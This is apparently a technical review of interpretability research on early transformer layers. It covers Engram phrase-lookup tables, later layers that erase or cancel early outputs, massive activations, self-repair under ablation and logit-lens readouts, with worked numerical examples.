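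Averaging over positions can therefore reverse a neuron's apparent effect. Suppose g is 2 at 5% of positions and −1 at the other 95%. Swish is then 1.76 and −0.27 respectively, with an average of about −0.17. The neuron would count as opposing its input, although it reinforces that input whenever the gate is open. This could explain part of the disagreement, especially as the gates of enrichment neurons tend to be open less often. Choosing the sixteen strongest neurons may add to the disagreement, because it would tend to select neurons whose gates are often open, and those lean towards depletion.

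Both measures are correct. The weights show what happens if the gate opens, and the average shows the typical response to a small change, including at the many positions where the gate is closed. A researcher would need the activations at a particular word to learn what an early layer contributes to that word's meaning.

### The proposed link to factual recall

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons carry out one of the first steps of factual recall. They build on a 2023 account by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, in which a model first adds related concepts to its representation of a subject. For example, the state at "Ireland" might gain information about Dublin before the model needs to name a capital. The suggestion is plausible because the neurons are in about the right layers and write something similar to what they read.

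The 2025 study does not test this. A test would require switching off these neurons and checking whether the model could still recall facts, and the researchers leave such ablations to future work. *Weakening Neurons* (September 2026), their follow-up with two more co-authors, examines the neurons that reduce what they read and describes the influence of these neurons as outsize.

Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to study recall. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This fits a process that gathers related concepts, but the finding is about neurons in general and doesn't show that enrichment neurons contribute more than others.

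It also shows why an ablation would be hard to interpret. If many neurons support the same fact, the model could still answer correctly after losing a few enrichment neurons that normally contribute to the answer. Removing all the enrichment neurons would take out more than a fifth of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, and the model might then fail at recall only because the removal had damaged all its abilities.

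## Replacing early-layer work with a lookup table

The effects of removing part of a trained model are often hard to interpret. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead trained models with an added part, a table that supplies fixed phrases, which *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls Engram. If early layers normally use some of their capacity to recognise such phrases, the table should free that capacity for something else.

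They start from an example by Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), who used Patchscopes to describe in words a model's state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales".

| Layer | Decoded meaning of the state on "Wales" |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

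The phrase always refers to the same person, but the model uses six layers of attention and MLPs to identify that person. Cheng and colleagues regard this as a compute-intensive way of rebuilding a lookup table each time the phrase appears.

### How Engram looks up a phrase

Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization, so "Apple" and "apple" share an ID. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. At each position, it then takes the last two tokens as one sequence and the last three as another.

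There are billions of possible pairs, too many to give each its own row in a table. Engram therefore chooses a row for each pair or triple with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the IDs into a row number, and unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. To limit the confusion, it looks up each pair and triple eight times, with a different hash function and table each time, because two phrases that share a row in one table rarely do so in all of them. It joins the sixteen resulting vectors into one memory vector, e.

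Collisions may not matter much. In *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, Lin (2026) gave the 100,000 most frequent token pairs and the 100,000 most frequent token triples their own rows in a small 12-layer model. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 4.480 with these rows and 4.481 without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. But the model trained on only about 82 million tokens, so this is weak evidence about large models.

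The memory vector is the same wherever the phrase appears. "The Prince of Wales" is a title, but it is also the name of many British pubs, and the table returns one vector for both. Engram therefore scales the result by a gate that depends on the current state h. One learned matrix turns e into a key k, another turns it into a value v, and the gate is

gate = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

where d is the width of the residual stream and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Leaving aside learned scaling factors, norm stretches or shrinks a vector to length √d, so the number inside σ is √d times the cosine similarity of h and k. In a model of width 1,024, √d is 32. A similarity of 0.1 gives σ(3.2), a gate of about 0.96, while −0.1 gives about 0.04.

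A similarity of zero between the key and the state gives a gate of 0.5, so a retrieved vector unrelated to the context still passes through at half strength. To suppress it, the model must learn a key that points away from the state. This gate controls a signal from outside the residual stream, whereas gated neurons in an ordinary MLP compute both of their signals from the state.

Engram multiplies v by the gate, blends in a little from neighbouring positions, and adds the result to the residual stream just before the layer's attention. The blending hardly matters, and DeepSeek later dropped it.

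The design covers only part of its motivating example. At "Wales", the longest phrase it can look up is "Princess of Wales", because "Diana" is four tokens back. The table could supply what the model computes by layer 5, but the model would still need attention to bring in "Diana".

### Where the table helps most

Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. In their main comparison, both models have 30 layers and 26.7 billion parameters. One chooses among 72 experts in each layer. The other chooses among 55 and has a 5.7-billion-parameter table, which feeds into layers 2 and 15 (counting from 1).

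The table lowered the loss on held-out text from 1.634 to 1.622. It raised scores by 3.0 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and by 5.0 points on BBH, a test of reasoning. A better memory would explain the MMLU gain. Cheng and colleagues attribute the BBH gain to the early layers no longer having to rebuild phrases.

They also argue that the table frees attention for distant text. To test this, they took an Engram model from earlier in training, when its loss matched the baseline's, and trained both models further on long texts. On a test of finding several facts in a long text, the baseline scored 84.2 and the Engram model 97.0. The gain alone doesn't show that any attention head changed what it does.

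The researchers added a table with 1.6 billion parameters to a 12-layer model and tried it at different layers to find the best position. The loss was 1.808 without the table and 1.770 with it at layer 2, the best single position. Layer 1 was worse, and the benefit shrank as the table moved deeper. Splitting the same table between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss only slightly further, to 1.768. Part of the drop from 1.808 must come from the extra parameters, because the model without the table is smaller.

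Cheng and colleagues explain the result as a compromise between placing the table early enough to save the layers work and giving the gate context. At the entrance to layer 1, the state on "Wales" is just the embedding of "Wales", so the gate can't respond to anything earlier in the text. By layer 2, one round of attention has added information from the preceding words. In "He ordered a pint at the Prince of Wales", the state on "Wales" could then include information about the pint, and the gate could reduce the influence of the royal-title meaning.

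*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) casts doubt on the first half of this explanation. It repeats the placement test with a similar table, again keeping the number of table parameters fixed.

| Position of the table | Loss | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.4 |
| Layer 1 | 1.541 | 47.3 |
| Layer 2 | 1.541 | 47.9 |
| Layer 4 | 1.544 | 46.9 |
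| Layer 10 | 1.544 | 46.6 |
| Layer 15 | 1.543 | 47.4 |
| Layer 25 | 1.541 | 47.4 |

A table at layer 25 lowers the loss as much as one at layer 2, even though it comes too late to give layers 3 to 24 a ready-made phrase. Most of the benefit in these models must therefore come from something that is useful at any depth, possibly statistics about which token tends to follow the last two or three. The Qwen team chose layer 2 for a practical reason. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows from slower memory while the first layer is running.

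The Qwen team also compared models of equal total size, removing experts to make room for the table. At best, the loss fell from 1.202 to 1.197, and the benchmarks showed no clear improvement, whereas Cheng and colleagues report gains.

### From similar representations to effective depth

Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram works like extra depth. Their first piece of evidence is that the logit lens's predictions were closer to the model's final predictions with Engram than in the baseline, especially in the early layers. The lens is unreliable in those layers, and there is also a simpler explanation for the result. Given "Princess of", the table can directly promote "Wales" as the next token, which would bring the lens's prediction closer to the final one even if the model had done no more processing of the sentence.

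The second piece of evidence compares representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run the same texts through two models and collect the states at one layer of each in matrices X and Y, with one row per text and the average subtracted. In its basic linear form,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the texts in the same way, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. It doesn't require the two models to use the same directions, which makes it suitable for models trained separately.

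Cheng and colleagues compared the two models' states on the last tokens of named entities. For each Engram layer, they found the five most similar baseline layers and averaged their layer numbers, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Layer 5 of the Engram model corresponded to about layer 12 of the baseline. The averaging inflates the result for the lowest layers. Even if a model were compared with itself, layer 1 could match layers 1 to 5, giving an average of 3. Layer 5 has neighbours on both sides, so this effect can't account for a shift of seven layers.

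A more serious problem is that CKA mostly reflects whatever varies most. Suppose that the baseline's layer 12 encodes two independent things about a name, its type (person or place) and its role in the sentence, and that the states vary three times as much with type as with role. Suppose also that the Engram model's layer 5 encodes type in the same way and role not at all. The CKA between them would be

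81 / (√82 × 9) ≈ 0.99

although layer 5 lacks everything the baseline had worked out about the sentence. A table could produce this pattern by supplying the type of each name. The choice of texts makes that more likely, since the ends of names are where a phrase table has the most to add. The shift of seven layers may not apply to other tokens.

If the table adds depth, a model with one should need fewer layers. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lngram* with a related design, whose lookup keys are codes computed from the state rather than token IDs. In their 24-layer model, CKA suggested a gain of two to three layers around the middle of the stack. They then trained a 23-layer version, which averaged 52.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for a 24-layer model without the table and 52.9% for the 24-layer model with it.

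So the table made up for one missing layer on average, though not on every test. The shorter model scored below the baseline on MMLU and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The MMLU result means little, because all the models scored between 23 and 26%, and guessing gives 25%. The experiment also did not test a 23-layer model without the table. If that model did nearly as well as the 24-layer baseline, the result would be weak evidence that the table can replace a layer. Nobody has shown that Engram could replace close to seven layers.

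### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also took the trained 27-billion-parameter model and suppressed the table's output. The model kept 29 to 44% of its original score on tests of factual knowledge and 81 to 93% on tests of reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text.

The paper concludes that the table is the model's main store of facts. The test can't show what the early layers of an ordinary model do, because the backbone (the rest of the model) had trained with the table throughout and had no chance to adapt to losing it. But the reading results limit how much phrase recognition the table could have taken over. Reading passages are full of names and set phrases, and a backbone that had left all of them to the table should have done much worse without it.

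DeepSeek has since built Engram into a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model with 552 billion parameters in the backbone and 196 billion more in the tables. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set all of the model's tables to zero. Accuracy on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works, fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a more general quiz, fell only from 82.8% to 68.4%. The model thus kept 83% of its TriviaQA score, while the earlier Engram model had kept 29%. In the newer model, the backbone evidently holds most of the commonly known facts, and the tables matter most for rare ones.

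The table doesn't always help, either. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) reports that the table's effect on scientific reasoning varies with the question, the task and the layer where it enters, and that some of its contributions are harmful.

### Which phrases get through the gate

Cheng and colleagues plotted the gate over sample texts and found, as they had hoped, that it opened at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way". Their model has eight gates per token, because it has tables at two layers and divides the residual stream into four parallel branches, each with its own gate. They showed only the gates that best matched recognisable phrases, and they say that not every branch had an interpretable pattern.

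Chen and colleagues systematically recorded the gates of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and found that they tend to be smaller for frequent phrases. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one branch's gate at layer 2 was 0.035 at "The", whose table rows had come up about half a million times in a sample of 115 million tokens. The gate was between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three fragments of "Pianoplayers", whose rows had come up at most 15 times.

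Those are the largest gates in the question, but they are far below one half, so they are "open" only relative to the others. The released model computes the gate a little differently, taking the square root of the absolute value of the number inside σ and then restoring its sign. In the earlier example, similarities of 0.1 and −0.1 would then give gates of 0.86 and 0.14 instead of 0.96 and 0.04. A gate of 0.26 still requires a negative number inside σ, so even at "Pianoplayers" the match between state and key is slightly negative.

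Across 4,000 PopQA questions, 32% of the two-token lookups at layer 2 retrieved rows that had come up more than 1,000 times. These lookups accounted for only 3.8% of the total importance, as estimated from the gate and the size of the retrieved vector. Another 14% of the lookups retrieved rows that had never come up in the sample, and these accounted for 23% of the importance.

Lin found the opposite in the small model, where the gate favoured frequent phrases. It did so even late in training, when the model was predicting worse after frequent phrases than after rare ones. Chen and colleagues note that this preference shrank during training. Perhaps a model first uses the table for common phrases and relies on it less as the backbone learns them. If so, a fully trained model would get the least from the table on the common phrases that were thought to burden its early layers.

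The gate also responds to context, more so at layer 15 than at layer 2. At layer 15, the gate for "a good" was much larger in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". For rows that came up repeatedly in ordinary English text, the row's identity explained 92% of the variation in gate strength (on a logarithmic scale) at layer 2, but only 67% at layer 15. So at layer 2, the gate's strength is mostly fixed by the phrase. This fits Cheng and colleagues' view that early states give the gate less information, and it suggests that one round of attention adds only a little.

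An intervention confirms that the context-dependent part matters. Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, which lowered PopQA accuracy, and then restored some precision for 41% of the lookups. Choosing these lookups by the importance estimate, with the gate's actual value each time, recovered 96% of the accuracy that restoring the same precision to every lookup would have. Using each row's average gate value instead recovered 58%, and choosing at random recovered 41%.

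### A table of random numbers

In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) added Engram to a 24-layer model that generates images one small patch at a time. They measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. No version with a table beat the plain model of the same total size, which had an FID of 2.02.

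Wang and colleagues then trained a model whose table contained random numbers that never changed, and it scored 2.53, compared with 2.43 for a learned table. But switching off the table's output in the trained model ruined the images, raising the FID on a smaller sample from 4.9 to 115. Fixing the gate at 0.1 everywhere worked slightly better than the learned gate. They conclude that the model depends on the added pathway but hardly on what the table has learned.

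Even a frozen random table gives each combination of recent patches its own fixed code, which the trained layers around it can learn to use. This would give the model information about the immediately preceding patches without attention, much as early attention heads do for nearby words. The result is good evidence against stored knowledge in this model, but the pathway could still be taking over some local processing.

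Another of their tests has a similar gap. They replaced the lookup's input with patches from other images, and it made almost no difference whether those images showed the same kind of object. But a table of local patterns would store things like patches of sky or fur, and another picture of the same kind of dog needn't have the same patch in the same place. Only about 63% of the top five predictions stayed the same after the substitution, so the model does use the lookup to some extent.

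These findings probably don't carry over directly to text. Phrases such as "Princess of Wales" have specific meanings that image patches lack, and the losses on PopQA show that language models rely on what their tables have learned. However, those losses concern facts, while the proposed benefit for early layers is less work recognizing phrases. Training a language model with a frozen random table would help separate the two effects. If its early layers still resembled much deeper layers of the baseline, that shift could not depend on stored phrase meanings.

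## Later layers that erase what early layers wrote

In clean-up, a component writes a vector into the residual stream, other components use it, and a later component cancels it by writing its negative. An early layer could therefore strongly affect the layers just above it and still leave almost no trace at the output.

In the earlier example of cancellation, an early head adds 2 to the logit for "Rome" and a later component subtracts 1.8, leaving 0.2. Suppose the later component is a head that removes 90% of the early head's output, and that a component between them used that output to find "Colosseum" and so added 3 to the logit for "Rome". Neither head's attribution includes that 3. Ignoring normalisation, deleting the early head would lower the logit by 3.2. Its attribution of +2 therefore greatly overstates its direct contribution, which is only 0.2 after the removal, and understates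 how much the model depends on it.

This calculation assumes that the later head removes less when there is less to remove. If it subtracted 1.8 regardless of what the early head did, deleting the early head would lower the output by 5 logits. A test for clean-up therefore has to show that the removal depends on the original write.

### A head that the next layers erase

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, ran such a test on gelu-4l, a small research model with four layers (0 to 3), eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. To track how much of a component's output b is present in a state a, they used the projection ratio:

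projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means that the output b is fully present, and 0 means that nothing remains along its direction. When a is another component's output, a ratio of −0.5 means that this component removes half of b.

The ratio was measured for every component on 300 prompts from the model's training data. L0H2, head 2 in layer 0, was the clearest case of erasure. Its median ratio rose to about 1 after the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention in layer 2.

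Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output. Their combined median ratio was −0.907 (−0.903 in the team's first analysis), so they typically removed about 90% of that output. In a quarter of cases the ratio was below −1.12, so they removed more than L0H2 had written.

To find out whether these heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output from the input to their value vectors. The heads still attended to the same positions but could no longer copy anything from L0H2. The ratio stayed at 0.91 after layer 2's attention, so most of the removal depends on what L0H2 wrote. The ratio then fell in the rest of the model, which suggests that later components also remove some of L0H2's output.

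### Four prompts that mislead attribution

The researchers then looked for tokens whose unembedding columns align with L0H2's output, and for each token they wrote a prompt that it would naturally continue.

| End of the prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
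| "def", inside a Python class | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

In all four, direct logit attribution gives L0H2 substantial credit for the top prediction. But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length, its credit barely changed, while that of four other heads with high attributions changed greatly. L0H2 evidently favours "bottom" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard.

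That alone doesn't prove that its preference fails to reach the output, because a constant bias could also reach it. The evidence that it fails to do so comes from the projection ratios. The researchers also chose the tokens to produce misleading results, so the prompts show that attribution can fail, but not how often.

As a broader check, the researchers compared how much L0H2 and the six heads each contributed to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens, at about 30,000 positions in ordinary text. The correlation was only −0.159, presumably because the six heads also do other things. When the researchers kept only the part of the heads' output that depends on L0H2, the correlation was −0.716 in the first analysis and −0.702 in the paper. The slope was −0.613, so on average the heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent effect on the logit difference. That is less than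 the 90% the heads removed from its vector, perhaps because they also write in other directions that affect the logits.

L0H2's function isn't entirely clear, but it resembles heads that carry information about position, which would explain why the words hardly affect it. The study therefore shows that later layers can erase an early head's output, but not that they erase information about meaning. It also doesn't identify which components use the output before later layers erase it.

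### Huge values that last until the final layers

Nobody seems to have repeated this full test in a larger model. The closest evidence concerns massive activations, values in the stream that can be thousands of times larger than usual and occur in a few dimensions on a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced them through seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One or two early components write the huge values, and components near the end write values of similar size with the opposite sign. The table shows the four Qwen models, with layers numbered from 1.

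| Model | Layers in model | Written by | Removed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs in layers 4 and 5 | MLP in layer 27, attention in layer 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP in layer 5 | MLPs in layers 45 to 47, attention in layer 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP in layer 7 | MLPs in layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP in layer 7 | Attention in layer 40 |

The MLPs produce such large values with gated neurons whose two input vectors are nearly parallel. In Llama 2 7B, the gate passes its input almost unchanged on the affected tokens, so the neuron roughly squares the strength of the match between the state and the input direction. A match ten times as strong then produces an output about a hundred times as large. The huge values appear on only a few tokens because few tokens match that direction well.

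In this case, evidence also suggests that other layers use the signal before it disappears. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes removing the first-layer MLP's output at the start-of-text token in Llama 3 8B. Without it, heads no longer formed attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention regardless of their content. The states also stayed more varied, and an entropy measure of their variety remained near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

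So large models can write a signal early, use it for most of their depth and remove it near the end. But Sun and colleagues describe the resulting states as nearly constant, much like fixed parameters, so these states carry little information about the text. Not every model removes the signal. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) includes a standard transformer in which the huge values kept growing until the output.

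### Layers that write against the stream

Measurements on ordinary tokens cover more of what early layers do, but they show less precisely which parts of the model remove what. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, calculated the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. A negative value means the layer opposes what is already there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for some layers after that, and largely negative through the rest of the first half. It switched sharply to positive around the middle.

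Hu, Zhou and Zhang found the same sequence in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The switch to reinforcement came between 43% and 75% of the way through the layers. If the negative phase is clean-up, much of it happens soon after the early layers, long before the output.

A negative similarity between a layer's output and the stream is only weak evidence that the layer erases what early layers wrote, though. The stream combines the embedding with the output of every layer below, so the measurement doesn't identify which layer's output is being opposed. A layer that only shrank the large component shared by all states would also produce a negative similarity. Csordás and colleagues add that the measure misses new features that a layer writes while erasing old ones, and that it is harder to interpret when features have overlapping directions.

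*Neurons in Large Language Models* reports that some neurons remove a more specific piece of information, the identity of the current token. Over 80% of the OPT neurons that respond only to one to five particular tokens suppress those tokens. For example, one neuron in layer 5 of the 66-billion-parameter model detects "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions" as next tokens, and suppresses "weather" itself.

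Suppressing a token is different from burying it. Suppose the part of a state that identifies "weather" has length 1. If later layers make the whole state ten times as long by adding to it in other directions, that part still has length 1 but is a smaller share of the total. A neuron that writes the negative of that part makes it shorter. The OPT result is the best evidence here that a model removes information about words, but that information comes from the embedding, not from an early layer. The evidence for removal also comes from the neurons' weights, not from measuring how much of the embedding remains.

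### Partial cancellation inside a layer

"Cancel" can also describe an MLP whose effect looks small once its output joins the residual stream. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) studied this in BERT-style models, the smallest GPT-2 and a small OPT model. They split the state at each position into the parts that come from each input token, and measured each token's influence by the length of its part. An MLP can change the relative lengths of these parts because attention has already mixed information from several tokens into the MLP's input.

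In GPT-2's first layer, the MLP most strongly amplified links between fragments such as "stud" and "ies" or "begin" and "ning". This fits the evidence that early MLPs help join fragments into words.

The proportions changed noticeably in the MLP's output but moved much of the way back once the researchers included the residual stream and the next normalisation. For example, suppose the stream at "ies" contains a part of length 2 from "stud" and one of length 8 from "ies", while the MLP's output contains a part of length 3 from "stud" and one of length 1 from "ies". "Stud" dominates the MLP's output, but if the matching parts point in the same directions, their sums have lengths 5 and 9, so "ies" dominates again. The sum still includes the MLP's full contribution, and no component has written its negative.

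In most layers, the residual stream was more than twice as long as the MLP's output. Normalisation added to the cancellation because its learned weights tended to shrink the dimensions where the MLP's output was largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest of these weights, the average change caused by GPT-2's MLPs fell from 0.15 to 0.02 (where 0 means no change in the ranking of influences). The stream diluted the MLPs less in GPT-2's early layers, so this kind of cancellation is weakest in the layers where fragments are joining.

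### Why clean-up can look like self-repair

Clean-up also affects ablation experiments. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time and found that other layers compensated for the loss. They also found that late MLPs lower the score of the most likely token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation for single heads as

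self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the example with the two heads and "Rome", if we leave out the component between them, deleting the early head would lower the logit by 0.2 instead of 2. Self-repair would be 1.8 because the later head would have nothing left to remove, even though no component had taken over the early head's job.

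Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, mostly for heads in later layers. It was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the prediction improved without the head. The final normalisation may account for 30% of the self-repair. Removing a head usually shortens the state vector, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. For example, a head might contribute 0.5 to a correct logit of 15. If removing it raises the scale by 2%, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so more than half of the 0.5 loss is recovered without any other component changing its output.

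Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from opposition already present in the intact model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the answer. They varied that signal by a factor λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it, and measured how later units contributed to the answer:

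contribution = c + γλ

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at other settings fairly well. The gradual change suggests that these units don't switch on only after damage. The slope was negative for 52 of them, making them counterweights in the study's terms.

A counterweight doesn't necessarily oppose the answer in the intact model. A unit contributes c without the signal and c + γ with it. With c = 0.1 and γ = −0.3, it contributes −0.2 normally and 0.1 once the signal is gone, so removing the signal ends its opposition. With c = 0.5 and the same γ, it contributes 0.2 normally and 0.5 afterwards, as we would expect of a backup. Even a unit that opposes the answer may do so without writing the negative of the original vector.

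Both patterns appear in a task where a sentence mentions two people, repeats one name and leaves the model to supply the other. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. Other heads act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that eight known backup heads look unimportant when researchers remove heads one at a time from the intact model. Ranking heads by this test distinguished the backups from other heads with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking them by how much more they matter after researchers remove the three main heads raised the AUROC to 0.94.

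Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated these effects on the same task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. When they removed ten of the GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve the name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, the net response of other components for 0.51, and normalisation for most of the rest. In Pythia models, the recovery depended strongly on model size. After a direct loss of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model ended up slightly above its normal score, but the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38.

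None of this shows how much self-repair affects early layers. The neurons whose signal Ahmad and colleagues varied are all more than halfway up their models. They note that direct logit attribution becomes less reliable further from the output, which may be why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. Researchers could use weights to look for components that might respond to an early head, because they found that the size of a unit's slope was related to how closely its input weights matched the vector that the original neuron writes.

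### Giving later layers the first layer's values

If later layers lose useful early information, restoring access to it should help. Gunasekaran, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *SATFormer*, built a model in which every later attention head can reuse the value vectors from the first layer. At layer n, the value at a position becomes

new value = Vₙ + αV₁

where the gate α is zero or positive and depends on the current state, so it can differ between tokens and heads. An earlier design, ResFormer, also adds V₁ but uses one fixed weight per layer. The table gives the loss on held-out text for models trained on the same data.

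| Parameters | Standard transformer | ResFormer | SATFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.707 | 2.674 | 2.648 |
| 340 million | 2.461 | 2.429 | 2.415 |
| 760 million | 2.256 | 2.246 | 2.242 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.152 | 2.150 | 2.139 |

SATFormer also averaged 29.9 on six tests of finding information in a text, compared with 28.4 for ResFormer and 28.1 for the standard model. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences may be noise. In a test of finding one fact in a long text, SATFormer scored 33% and the standard model 68% at 4,000 tokens, the length used in training, but at 32,000 tokens SATFormer scored 46% and the standard model 7%.

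The gates were mostly near zero in the early layers and opened in a few heads in the later ones. Forcing them to zero made predictions worse, and so did replacing them with their average, so the model uses both the extra values and the ability to select them. Some of the largest losses came from changing gates in earlier layers, where they were barely open.

These gains are at most evidence that later layers benefit from a cleaner copy of the token. They don't imply that the standard model loses what its early layers computed. First-layer attention takes only raw embeddings as input, so V₁ can restore a token's identity, but not the word that early layers built from several fragments or the meaning they worked out from context.

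That would fit the OPT neurons that suppress the current token, and Rizwan and colleagues' finding that the token is hardest to identify with probes around the middle of a model. But a standard model might still contain the token in a form that a head can't easily extract, in which case SATFormer helps by supplying it in a more convenient form. The shortcut also changes training, because errors in later layers can directly adjust the first layer's value weights. Gunasekaran and colleagues don't claim to have fully established the cause.

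*Depth Memory* (2026) describes a design in which later layers can query the stored outputs of earlier ones. When the layers read from this memory instead of the residual stream, the loss rose by 0.13, so the memory works as a supplement to the stream. To learn whether models lose early results, researchers could check whether layers mainly retrieve outputs that later components have removed from the stream.

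### Possible reasons for clean-up

Elhage and colleagues originally suggested that clean-up frees space in a crowded residual stream. If so, other components should write new information into the cleared direction. Janiak and colleagues did not test this for L0H2, so their result is consistent with the explanation but does not specifically support it.

Later layers may also erase massive activations to protect the output. A state with 4,096 values of about 1 has a length of 64. Adding a single value of 1,000 raises the length to about 1,002, and normalisation then shrinks the other values to about 6% of their usual size. If the huge value remained at the end, the ordinary features at that position would have little influence on the prediction.

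The best-supported explanation for heads that suppress a predicted name is that they correct early guesses. In the four smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the correct name's lead over the wrong one rose above its final value in the intermediate layers and then fell. In the two largest models, the lead was highest at the output. Suppression offset about 25% of the final lead in the smallest model, compared with 5% in the largest. The overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together during training, but nobody altered the overshoot to test whether the suppression would change.

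This explanation fits L0H2 less well, because that head carries information about position, not a prediction of the next word. But its vector happens to make "bottom" and "Church" more likely, so removing it would also remove an accidental bias from the predictions.

Some clean-up may be a by-product of how a model's design and training interact. Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the design, without making the model worse at predicting text. A model can therefore predict well without writing and then removing these activations, although one that has learned to do so may rely on it.

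*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a design that could help separate these explanations. It has one stream that layers can write to and erase, and a protected stream that they can only add to. By the end of training, the unembedding reads only the protected stream, so layers have less need to erase temporary work to protect the output. If they still erased it from the first stream, that would suggest that erasing frees space or is a by-product of training.

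A simpler test for gelu-4l would be to repeat the intervention that stopped the layer 2 heads from erasing L0H2's output and measure how well the model predicts text. If the predictions hardly changed, the erasure would probably be incidental. If they got worse, removing the leftover vector just before the unembedding would show whether it had disrupted the later layers or only biased the logits.

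## Decoding early layers with lenses

If later layers erase part of what early layers write, the model's output won't reliably show it. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens instead translate the residual stream into words partway through the model. They can produce quite different words from the same early layer, so some apparent properties of early layers may be artifacts of the lens.

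### Frequent words in the first layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) gave Wikipedia passages cut off at random points to four open models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B) and recorded which next token ranked first at each layer. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text. In Pythia-6.9B, one of these ten ranked first more than 75% of the time at the first layer, compared with 33% at the last.

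Roughly 60 to 80% of the tokens that ranked first in early layers no longer ranked first by the final layer. When the first layer's top token was rare, the final prediction was almost always different. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In their account, the early layers have gathered little context, so the model relies on how common each token is, and later layers replace these guesses with tokens that fit the passage.

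The early predictions seem to be better than a fixed guess. "The" makes up only 4 to 5% of the text, so a readout that always predicted "the" would rarely match the final prediction, even if the model predicts "the" somewhat more often than it occurs. But about 20% of the frequent tokens that rank first in Pythia's first layer still rank first in the last layer. The readout probably depends on the current token, since "the" is a good guess after "in" and a bad one after "a".

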